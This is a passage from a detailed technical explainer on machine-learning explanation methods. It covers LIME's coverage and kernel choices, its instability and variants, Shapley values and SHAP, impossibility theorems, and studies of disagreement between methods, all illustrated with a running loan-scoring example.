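The coverage of a set of explanations V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

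c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one case i in V

Suppose LIME has explained four messages, and every word in an explanation has a weight of 1:

| Message | Posting | Host | Re | God | Church | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 |
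| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | |

If the reader will look at two explanations, the program first picks message 2, which has the highest coverage. Message 1 would add nothing, because both of its words are already in message 2. Message 3 would add 1.41 and message 4 would add 2.41, so the program picks message 4, although it had the lowest coverage on its own. Together, the two explanations cover all five words.

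Finding the best set takes too long when there are many cases, so the program adds one explanation at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set inside it. This property guarantees that the program reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The released software explains a random sample of 1,000 cases by default and returns five explanations.

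Coverage measures which features appear in the explanations but not how they affect the output. In the loan example with equal weighting, every applicant's explanation contains income, debt and history. A single explanation therefore gives full coverage, and showing a second would not increase it. The developer could miss that debt lowers the score only for applicants with an income, which is the main thing to know about this model.

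### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, using models that classified each review as positive or negative. They compared LIME with three other ways to choose up to ten words to explain a prediction. The first was Baehrens and colleagues' method, which uses the gradients of a global surrogate model. The second removed words one after another until the prediction changed, much as Martens and Provost had done. The third chose words at random.

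"Why Should I Trust You?" tested fidelity on logistic regressions and decision trees that used no more than ten words for any review, so their reasons could be read directly. LIME found over 90% of the words these models had used, on both sets of reviews. Word removal did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

This is good evidence that LIME finds the relevant words in a short text when the model uses only a few. The test did not check whether the weights had the right size or sign. It also could not include models too complex to read, which are the reason for using LIME, because nobody would know the correct words. It used 15,000 altered versions of each review, three times the software's current default.

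A second experiment simulated a user who has to decide which predictions to trust. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same when they removed those words from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation, and rejected a prediction if removing the marked words would have changed the result of LIME's formula. Simulated users given LIME's explanations made the best decisions for all four types of model tested, including a random forest that used word embeddings of the reviews.

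The rules somewhat favoured LIME. Word removal and random choice produce lists without weights, so simulated users of these methods rejected every prediction whose list contained a marked word, even if that word had not affected the prediction.

The third experiment was closest to the newsgroups case. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could learn to use them. In the test data, the words appeared equally often in both classes, so they no longer helped predict the class. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until the two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

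The simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked every artificial word in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, users with LIME chose the better forest more often than users with word removal. The gradient method was hardly better than guessing. Submodular pick helped most when users saw only a few explanations.

These users always knew which words were artificial. A real developer has to work that out, which is easy for "Posting" in a message about religion but can be hard for a laboratory value in a medical record. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with people, who had to rely on their own knowledge.

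### The limits that Ribeiro and colleagues named

Some reasons for a prediction do not correspond to any part of the input. If a model classifies photographs with a brownish sepia tint as "retro", the tint covers the whole image, so switching superpixels on and off cannot identify it. The person who sets up LIME decides what the parts are, and LIME can only explain predictions in terms of those parts.

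Speed was another limit. LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest with 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one classification by the Inception network. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that graphics processors and parallel computing would make explanations fast enough for people to use while they work. They left open how many altered versions LIME needs, how submodular pick could compare superpixels from different images, and whether real users would prefer decision trees to weighted lists.

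Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that a linear formula may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The loan model has this problem on a small scale, because a linear surrogate, like a naive Bayes classifier, gives debt the same effect whether or not the applicant has an income. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered versions and showing the result to the user.

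The released software calculates such a measure, R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The loan formula has a high R², 0.81, even though the surrogate gives the refused applicant a score of 0.375, nearly double the model's 0.2. R² can be high even when the fit is poor for the person who asked, because it measures the fit over all the altered versions together. The software also calculates the surrogate's output for the original input, and comparing that with the model's own output is a simple way to notice the problem.

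## When LIME's explanations change or mislead

LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction by the same model. The weights depend on how wide a neighborhood around the case the program uses, which altered versions of the case it happens to draw, and how it divides the input into parts. Whoever runs the program can change these settings, but the person who receives the chart usually cannot see them.

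### How the kernel width changes the answer

The kernel width sets how quickly an altered version loses influence as it becomes less like the original. For the refused loan applicant, four widths give four explanations:

| Kernel | Stable income | Existing debt | No long credit history | Surrogate's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Width of 1 | +0.29 | −0.29 | −0.22 | 0.25 |
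| Software's default | +0.41 | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.34 |
| Equal influence for all versions | +0.45 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.375 |

The model's score for her is 0.2 throughout. When all samples have equal influence, income has the largest weight and debt the second largest. With a very narrow kernel, debt has the largest weight and income the smallest.

Each ranking is useful for a different question. Under a very narrow kernel, only her own file and the three files that differ from it in one entry have any real influence, so each weight is the effect of changing that entry alone. The chart correctly shows that either having no debt or having a long history would be enough to get her the loan. The wide kernel averages over every kind of applicant, which is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the model relies on in general.

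The default is close to equal influence, so an applicant who receives a chart made with the default settings gets an answer close to the developer's.

A surrogate fitted with a narrow kernel can also be far off when several entries change at once. For someone with no income, no debt and a long history, it predicts 0.8, while the model gives 0.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the kernel width for a model trained on wine data, the weight of one feature changed sign. At very narrow widths, all the weights shrank to zero, probably because the software's small penalty on large weights dominates once the altered cases have almost no influence. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. A wide kernel prevents the weights from vanishing, but it also keeps the explanation close to an average over all cases.

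Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested whether LIME finds the features that matter near a particular case. They divided artificial data with eight features into six regions, and in each region three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. LIME tended to pick the features that separated the regions, even where other features determined the label. In one region, they drew the altered cases from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, and LIME found the right features. When they replaced the forest with gradient-boosted trees, the narrower neighbourhood helped again, but one of the wrong features still appeared.

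Narrower neighbourhoods also make explanations less stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how much the explanations of two nearby inputs can differ in a version of LIME for continuous features. Halving the neighbourhood's width doubles that limit.

Several variants of LIME are designed to strike a better compromise. According to Knab and colleagues, OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically to balance stability against fidelity, and GLIME draws its altered cases from a more local distribution. An automatic choice saves the developer some trial and error, but it cannot account for whether the reader is asking about one file or about applicants in general.

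Another remedy is to use a non-linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces one such variant, HF-LIME, and compares it with standard LIME at the default width. HF-LIME imitated the models more closely, and its error varied less from case to case. In the loan example, a surrogate that included income times debt and income times history would match the model exactly at any width. But the applicant would then have to understand that the effect of her debt depends on her income, which is harder to show with three bars.

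### Why repeated runs can disagree

Unlike the loan file, a document or a long application form has too many versions to try, so LIME draws some at random, and another run draws different ones. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number drawn. If LIME drew 100 random versions of the loan file and gave them equal influence, the weight for debt would typically differ from its true value of −0.20 by about 0.025. With 5,000 versions, the typical error would be less than 0.004.

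Larger inputs cause more trouble because LIME shows only a few of their parts. If two words have almost equal weights, one may appear in the explanation in one run and the other in the next. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports a similar effect in images. The display colours a region as positive or negative depending on whether its weight passes a fixed threshold, so a small random difference can reverse the colour. The survey argues that a method with inconsistent explanations must be producing some false ones. This is certainly true when two runs with the same settings give a part opposite signs.

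Repeated runs of LIME differ more in some cases than in others. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about electronics from messages about cryptography, and it labelled 92% of the test messages correctly. For one message, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" over 100 runs, and these words were relevant to the topic. For another message, the words it selected frequently were mostly uninformative.

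Zhang and colleagues got their most consistent results from a random forest trained to imitate the COMPAS risk categories. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME kept selecting the number of juvenile felonies, the number of prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They considered these explanations trustworthy because the runs agreed and the two defendants had the same top features. But such agreement rules out only random error, not systematic error, and in their own artificial data LIME had repeatedly favoured the wrong features. The explanations also describe the random forest rather than COMPAS itself, which may use race differently.

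Newer tests show similar variation. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), explanations for fault detection in energy systems were very consistent across ten repetitions. When a neural network predicted energy use, the explanations varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) calculates a stability index for LIME's explanations of four tree-based models trained on the German Credit data. The index was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosting program, so a lender's choice of model can affect how stable LIME's explanations are.

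### Variants that reduce the randomness

The simplest remedy is to draw more altered versions, which takes longer. Several variants try to get more consistent results in other ways. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compares some of them by how far the selected features overlap between runs, where 100% means that every run selected the same ones. The table gives the range over selected combinations of dataset and model:

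| Method | What it changes | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIME | – | 79–87% |
| ALIME | Uses a trained neural network to generate and weight altered cases | 87–94% |
| US-LIME | Concentrates on altered cases near the model's decision boundary | 91–98% |
| S-LIME | Estimates how many altered cases a stable result needs | 95–99% |
| BayLIME | Fits the formula with Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge | 97–100% |
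| DLIME | Uses real cases from a group of similar ones | 100% |

DLIME is deterministic, which removes the random differences. It sorts the training cases into groups in advance, finds the group closest to the case in question, and fits the formula to that group. But it relies on real cases, and a small dataset may contain few that resemble the person asking. In the same comparison, DLIME had lower fidelity than ITL-LIME, the paper's own method, which also reached 100% by borrowing real cases from a related dataset.

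BayLIME can be more stable than LIME because it combines the altered cases with what the analyst already believes about the weights. If the prior belief is strong, part of the agreement between repeated explanations comes from that belief and would remain even if the belief were wrong. S-LIME avoids this by adding altered cases until the selected features stop changing, but this may take a long time if the model is slow.

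These results are good evidence that a developer can make LIME more repeatable, but they do not show which variant is best. Knab and colleagues listed nearly 50 variants, 20 of which address stability, and found that about half had no public code. Many papers therefore compare a new variant only with standard LIME. Papers that include others often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available.

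The measures also differ. ITL-LIME compares lists of selected features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the weights, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares only the ranking of the weights. If every bar in a second chart were twice as long as in the first, all three measures would give a perfect score, even though the second chart would imply that paying off a debt has twice the effect.

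### Nearly identical inputs

Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near each case for the input that gave the largest value of

sensitivity = size of the change in the explanation ÷ size of the change in the input

They explained random forests trained on several standard datasets. In the Boston housing data, they found pairs of almost identical neighbourhoods with considerably different explanations. They also added a little noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities hardly changed, but LIME's explanations sometimes changed dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods they tested on digits, which they attributed to its use of a few superpixels. LIME's explanations of a simple linear classifier were stable.

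Some of the measured sensitivity may be random, since LIME can give different explanations for the same input. Some may also come from the ranges into which LIME groups values in tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two very similar cases on either side of a range boundary can get quite different explanations.

An explanation should sometimes change because the model's behaviour changes. In the lender's model, debt matters only for applicants with an income, so a faithful explanation has to differ between applicants with an income and those without. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore distinguish two purposes for explanations. A developer looking for faults may want to see every influence on the output, including noise in the background of an image. Someone who wants to understand the underlying subject needs to see the influences that stay the same across similar cases.

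Their remedy, published the same year in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, was to design networks that produce their own explanations and learn to keep them stable. This can help developers designing a new model, but a person who receives an explanation of an existing model still depends on LIME or a similar method.

### When an important feature gets a weight of zero

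LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients, but the proportion can be zero. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied a simplified version of the method with the model

output = 10 × first feature − 10 × second feature

With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first feature a weight of about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although both matter equally in the formula. With a width of 0.53, the second weight fell to zero while the first did not.

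Their later analysis found that this cannot happen with the released software, because the kernel width does not affect the weights for a linear model. The number of ranges does. For a linear model, the weight is

weight = coefficient × (average value in the case's own range − mean of the averages in the other ranges)

Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and $100,000. An applicant earns $52,000. LIME divides incomes into four ranges by default, and hers falls in the range from $50,000 to $75,000, where the average is $62,500. The other three ranges have averages of $12,500, $37,500 and $87,500, with a mean of about $45,800. Her range's average is about $16,700 higher than that mean, so LIME gives income a weight of +0.17.

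With five ranges, she falls into the $40,000 to $60,000 range, which has an average of $50,000. The averages of the other four ranges also have a mean of $50,000, so income gets a weight of 0. The model has not changed, and each extra $1,000 still raises her score.

The zero is correct in the narrow sense that a middle income neither raises nor lowers the score compared with the other ranges. But a reader who sees no bar for income could easily conclude that the model ignores it. The problem with the four-range version is that an applicant who earns $48,000 falls into the range below and gets a weight of −0.17, so a difference of $4,000 makes income count against the applicant instead of in their favour.

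Dividing features into ranges can also lead LIME to give a feature a large weight where the model's output does not change. LIME measures closeness by the number of features that fall into the same range as the original, so an altered case can count as close even when its actual values are far away. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on two features, with an output that rose in only one area. LIME gave one feature a high weight for cases far outside that area because they fell into the same range for that feature. They expect such errors to be less visible with many features, and suggest measuring distance with the actual values.

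The theory is more favourable for text. Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. They showed that LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The results of 100 runs with default settings matched this prediction. A linear text model is easy to interpret without LIME, though, so the result mainly shows that LIME passes a basic test.

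### Superpixels and unrealistic inputs

The person who sets up LIME also decides how to divide an input. Superpixels are based on differences in colour, so they may not match the objects that a viewer or a network recognises. DSEG-LIME creates more meaningful parts by using Segment Anything, a model trained to outline objects. It also lets the reader choose between coarse and fine parts. A better division makes the chart easier to understand, but the weights still depend on how the input is divided.

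When LIME hides parts of an image, the network may also react to the blank patches themselves, as with occlusion. Similarly, a sentence missing half its words is unlike most training texts, and altered table rows can be just as unrealistic. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, add that readers tend to interpret a weight as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, which is unrealistic for features that usually change together, such as cholesterol and body mass index. They also warn that a biased model can look harmless in explanations from LIME and similar methods, and a developer can build such a model on purpose.

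Some variants make the altered inputs more realistic. SS-LIME replaces words with similar ones, SLICE blurs superpixels, and other methods fill the gaps in an image with computer-generated content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested whether generated content makes explanations more stable. The researchers ran LIME and two methods that use generated content ten times each on 100 images. They then measured how well the rankings of the ten most important superpixels agreed across runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard LIME scored highest at 0.889, followed by the paper's own method, LILI, at 0.852 and LIME-G at 0.723.

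Realistic filling therefore did not improve stability. It could still be the better choice, because a plain patch can produce consistent but wrong explanations, and the stability test did not measure whether the explanations matched what the network relied on.

### What the reader of one chart cannot check

A developer can detect many of these faults with the ordinary software. Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times and plotted the spread of each weight. A developer can do the same, try other kernel widths and ranges, and test a large weight by changing that feature and running the model again. A doctor or loan officer may have access to the model but lack the time or training for such tests.

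The person affected by a prediction usually sees one chart and cannot run the model. Knab and colleagues note that someone who receives unstable explanations cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault. With only one explanation, she would not even know that it was unstable. Improved variants of LIME may not help her either, because many have no complete public code.

A user may also mistake LIME's explanation of a model for a fact about herself. Salih and colleagues trained four models on health records to identify people who had had a heart attack, and used LIME to explain their predictions for the same person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. All four explanations could be accurate, since the models may have learned different patterns, but a patient who saw only one might take it as medical advice.

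The default chart could lead the refused loan applicant to make a costly mistake, because it wrongly suggests that paying off her debt would not be enough to get the loan. Running LIME again with the same settings would not reveal the error, because her chart would be almost the same every time.

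## Shapley values, SHAP and disagreement between methods

LIME's weights need not add up to the score they explain. With the software's default kernel, the surrogate gives the refused loan applicant a score of 0.34, while the model gives her 0.2. Shapley values always add up. They also avoid the main failure of removing one feature at a time, which is that neither an income nor a guarantor gets any credit when either alone would have been enough for approval.

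In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the proceeds. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so Shapley gave each member the average of her amounts over all possible orders. To explain a prediction, a program treats the features as the members and the prediction as the proceeds. It starts from a baseline and changes one feature at a time to the applicant's value.

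### Averaging over every order

Suppose the baseline is an applicant with no income, no debt and no long history, who scores 0.1. The refused applicant has no long history either, so that feature stays the same and gets 0. That leaves two orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +0.5 (from 0.1 to 0.6) | −0.4 (from 0.6 to 0.2) |
| Debt first | +0.1 (from 0.1 to 0.2) | 0 (stays at 0.1) |
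| Average | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The averages add up to +0.1, exactly the difference between her score and the baseline's. The general formula is

attribution of feature i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × (output with S and i − output with S)

M is the number of features, and S is a set of features other than i that already have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every such set. The factor in square brackets is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

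By 2001, statisticians were using Shapley values to measure the importance of correlated features in linear regressions. This meant training a new model for every subset of features, as Lundberg and Lee explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In 2010, two years after Igor Kononenko's work with Robnik-Šikonja on removing one feature at a time, Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to single predictions. They kept the same trained model and filled in absent features with randomly drawn values. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang quote two of the axioms they used to justify choosing Shapley values: features with the same influence on a prediction get equal contributions, and a feature with no influence gets zero.

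Lundberg and Lee gave the approach a wider theory and the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They then proved that only one set of numbers has these three properties:

- The starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy).
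- A feature that is absent from the input gets zero (missingness).
- If a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall (consistency).

Those numbers are the Shapley values. The proof assumes that someone has already chosen what replaces an absent feature, and different choices give different Shapley values.

### The baseline sets the question

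The refused applicant's attributions change completely with the baseline:

| Baseline | Its score | Stable income | Existing debt | No long credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no debt, no long history | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Income, no debt, long history | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Average of all eight applicants | 0.325 | +0.1375 | −0.15 | −0.1125 | −0.125 |

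The values in each row add up exactly to the difference between her score and the baseline's. The first two rows match the integrated gradients for the same baselines, and again only the second shows what separates her from a successful applicant. The third compares her with the lender's applicants in general.

A refusal notice that listed the first row would be accurate but unhelpful. It would give her credit history a zero, although a long history would have raised her score to 0.5 and got her the loan. She could make sense of the numbers only if she knew which baseline the lender had chosen.

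### Kernel SHAP as a version of LIME

With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 combinations of present and absent features, so a direct calculation is slow. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with LIME's procedure, but it sets no limit on the number of features in the formula and replaces LIME's closeness with a particular weight:

weight = (M − 1) ÷ [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

In this formula, k is the number of features present, and (M choose k) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when none or all of the features are present, which forces the formula to match the baseline and the actual prediction.

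Kernel SHAP also gives high weights to combinations with very few or nearly all of the features present. With 15 features, a combination with one feature present counts 1,716 times as much as one with seven, and so does a combination with 14. Kernel SHAP needs the nearly empty combinations to measure what a feature does on its own, and the nearly complete ones to measure what it adds to all the others. LIME, by contrast, gives the least weight to combinations with almost every feature switched off.

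In the loan example, when all eight versions of her file counted equally, LIME gave income +0.45, debt −0.20 and the lack of a long history −0.15, with a starting value of 0.275. The Shapley weights leave these three attributions unchanged, because the lender's formula never multiplies all three features together. But they lower the starting value to 0.1, so the starting value and attributions add up to 0.2, her real score, instead of 0.375.

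The −0.20 understates how much paying off her debt would help, so a bar can be a poor guide to action even when the total is exact.

Lundberg and Lee also described faster versions for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

### TreeSHAP and the return of global rankings

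TreeSHAP, the version for trees that Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, did the most to spread SHAP. It calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. When a tree tests an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. It tracks all the feature combinations in one pass through the tree instead of trying each one separately. The calculation time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every extra feature. For 20 features and trees ten levels deep, this replaces a factor of about a million with a factor of 100.

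TreeSHAP also avoids a weakness of dividing a prediction along a tree's path, where a feature's share depends on the order in which the tree tests the features. When trees predicted the lender's decision, the path method gave debt either −0.25 or −0.5, depending on whether the tree tested debt or history first. The Shapley values are the same for both trees, at −0.29 each for debt and history and +0.21 for income.

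Once a program could explain one prediction quickly, developers could explain every case in a dataset and average the results:

importance of a feature = average size of its attribution over all cases, ignoring the sign

For the lender's score, with the average applicant as the baseline, this gives 0.225 for income, 0.10 for debt and 0.075 for credit history. The result is a global ranking like those developers had been getting from random forests since 2001. SHAP software can also plot each case as a dot coloured by the feature's value, so a developer can see the direction and spread of the effect.

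A SHAP ranking shows how much each feature moves a model's output. Unlike permutation importance, it is computed without labels, so it cannot show whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate. A feature that helps a model fit noise in its training data can rank high in SHAP even if shuffling it would not increase the error on new cases.

### Features that score without affecting the outcome

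Debt's importance of 0.10 is the average of 0.15 for applicants with an income and 0.05 for those without one. The 0.05 looks wrong, because debt doesn't affect the score of anyone without an income.

An applicant with a debt but neither an income nor a long history scores 0.1, and would score the same without the debt. Her debt still gets −0.05, because in some orders it is added before income. The calculation then averages over people with and without an income, and adding the debt lowers that average from 0.325 to 0.225. This is consistent with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's axiom, which guarantees a zero only when a feature makes no difference in any combination.

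Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider such scores a fundamental flaw. Their standard comes from logic. They look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction and from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets. For the applicant without an income, that single fact guarantees the score of 0.1, and nothing else in her file does, so her debt and credit history are irrelevant to the score. (They are relevant to her refusal, because together they would guarantee it even if she had an income.)

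Their simplest example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output equals the second, and otherwise it equals the third. For the input 1, 0, 1, the first two features guarantee an output of 0, so the third is irrelevant, but it still gets a Shapley value of 1/8. For the input 1, 1, 1, the first feature is relevant but gets a Shapley value of 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang then found a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one scored highest, at 0.17, while the three relevant ones each got −0.12. To find out how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features whose output is not constant:

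| Problem | Functions where it occurs for at least one input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a score other than zero | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| An irrelevant feature scores highest of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that these examples are artificial by pointing to how many there are. This is only partly convincing, because a list of all possible functions does not show how often the problem occurs in models trained on real data. But the lender's formula shows that the problem can occur in an ordinary model.

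A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant for a different question. The −0.05 correctly describes how debt shifts the average score when the calculation takes income into account in every possible order. But someone who reads it as a reason for her low score might pay off the debt and still score 0.1.

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in the sets that guarantee a prediction, with more weight for smaller sets. An irrelevant feature would always get zero. But the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for some models.

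They also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs from six small datasets. The software ranked the features in the right order for only 113 of those inputs, so its users may also have to deal with approximation errors.

### What to put in place of an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee handled an absent feature by averaging the model's output over the values the feature would plausibly have, given the features that are present. This average is hard to calculate, so they approximated it by assuming the features are independent. The exact and approximate versions can disagree about whether a feature matters.

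Suppose a lender uses a simpler formula, 0.1 + 0.5 × income, where income is 1 for applicants who have one and 0 for the rest. Half of all applicants have an income, and the same half have a salary account. An applicant who has both gets a score of 0.6, which is 0.25 above the average. If the program treats income and the account as independent, income gets +0.25 and the account gets 0. If it considers the connection between them, knowing one reveals the other, so each gets +0.125, even though the formula does not include the account.

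*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that the second version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. But the first version, like permutation importance, has the problem that it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with a salary account and no income.

A developer who wants to know which inputs a model uses should assume independence and check how the model behaves on unrealistic cases. The version that doesn't assume independence suits an analyst who wants to know what information the score reflects, for example whether it acts as a stand-in for a feature the lender is not allowed to use. A chart of SHAP values does not by itself show which version produced it.

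### An impossibility result and its conditions

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can work out how the model would respond to a change in that feature. They proved that she may do no better than random guessing, under these conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
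- The feature varies continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that interest her.
- The model could be any member of a class that can combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, while linear models do not.

An attribution can show that a feature put someone's score above or below the average without showing whether changing the feature would help. Suppose a lender scores people only on income, and a woman who earns $50,000 scores 0.4. Because income is the only feature, its attribution has to equal her score minus the average score. If the average is 0.3, income gets +0.1. If the lender then raises the scores of people who earn over $100,000 until the average is 0.5, income gets −0.1. The model has not changed near $50,000, so a small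 pay rise would have the same effect on her score as before.

The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near a case and any attribution, some model has both. A test that uses only the attribution therefore cannot guarantee a higher rate of correct detections than its worst-case rate of false alarms.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a case where researchers drew this kind of conclusion. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, the researchers interpreted a Shapley value close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

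A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The version of LIME tested sampled from a narrow range around each case. The released software samples from a much wider range, so it may not do as well.

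Their alternative is to choose a question and run the model until they can answer it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by 5% would move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such effects with no false alarms. The refused loan applicant's file has only three yes-or-no features, so seven more runs would cover every possible change to it.

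Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument starts from the fact that equally good models can differ in which of these features they rely on most. Fisher and colleagues reported a range of scores instead of one for the same reason.

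### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

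Nearly all of them said that the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

For a neural network trained on seven features from COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over large regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

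Some of this disagreement is expected. On the COMPAS and German Credit data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature, and the second measures how much the feature's current value contributes compared with a baseline. This is why the refused applicant's credit history has a gradient of +0.3 but a Shapley value of −0.1125.

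LIME and Kernel SHAP are harder to reconcile, because both are meant to show what each feature contributed. LIME's results vary randomly between runs, but Krishna and colleagues gave both methods plenty of samples, so this variation probably explains little of the disagreement.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. Their most common reasons were that a method had a better theory or was more recent (33%), that an explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

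Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. A developer who expected a text classifier to use religious words might have rejected the correct explanation, which listed "Posting".

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as using their favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it shows that experienced users lacked a common procedure.

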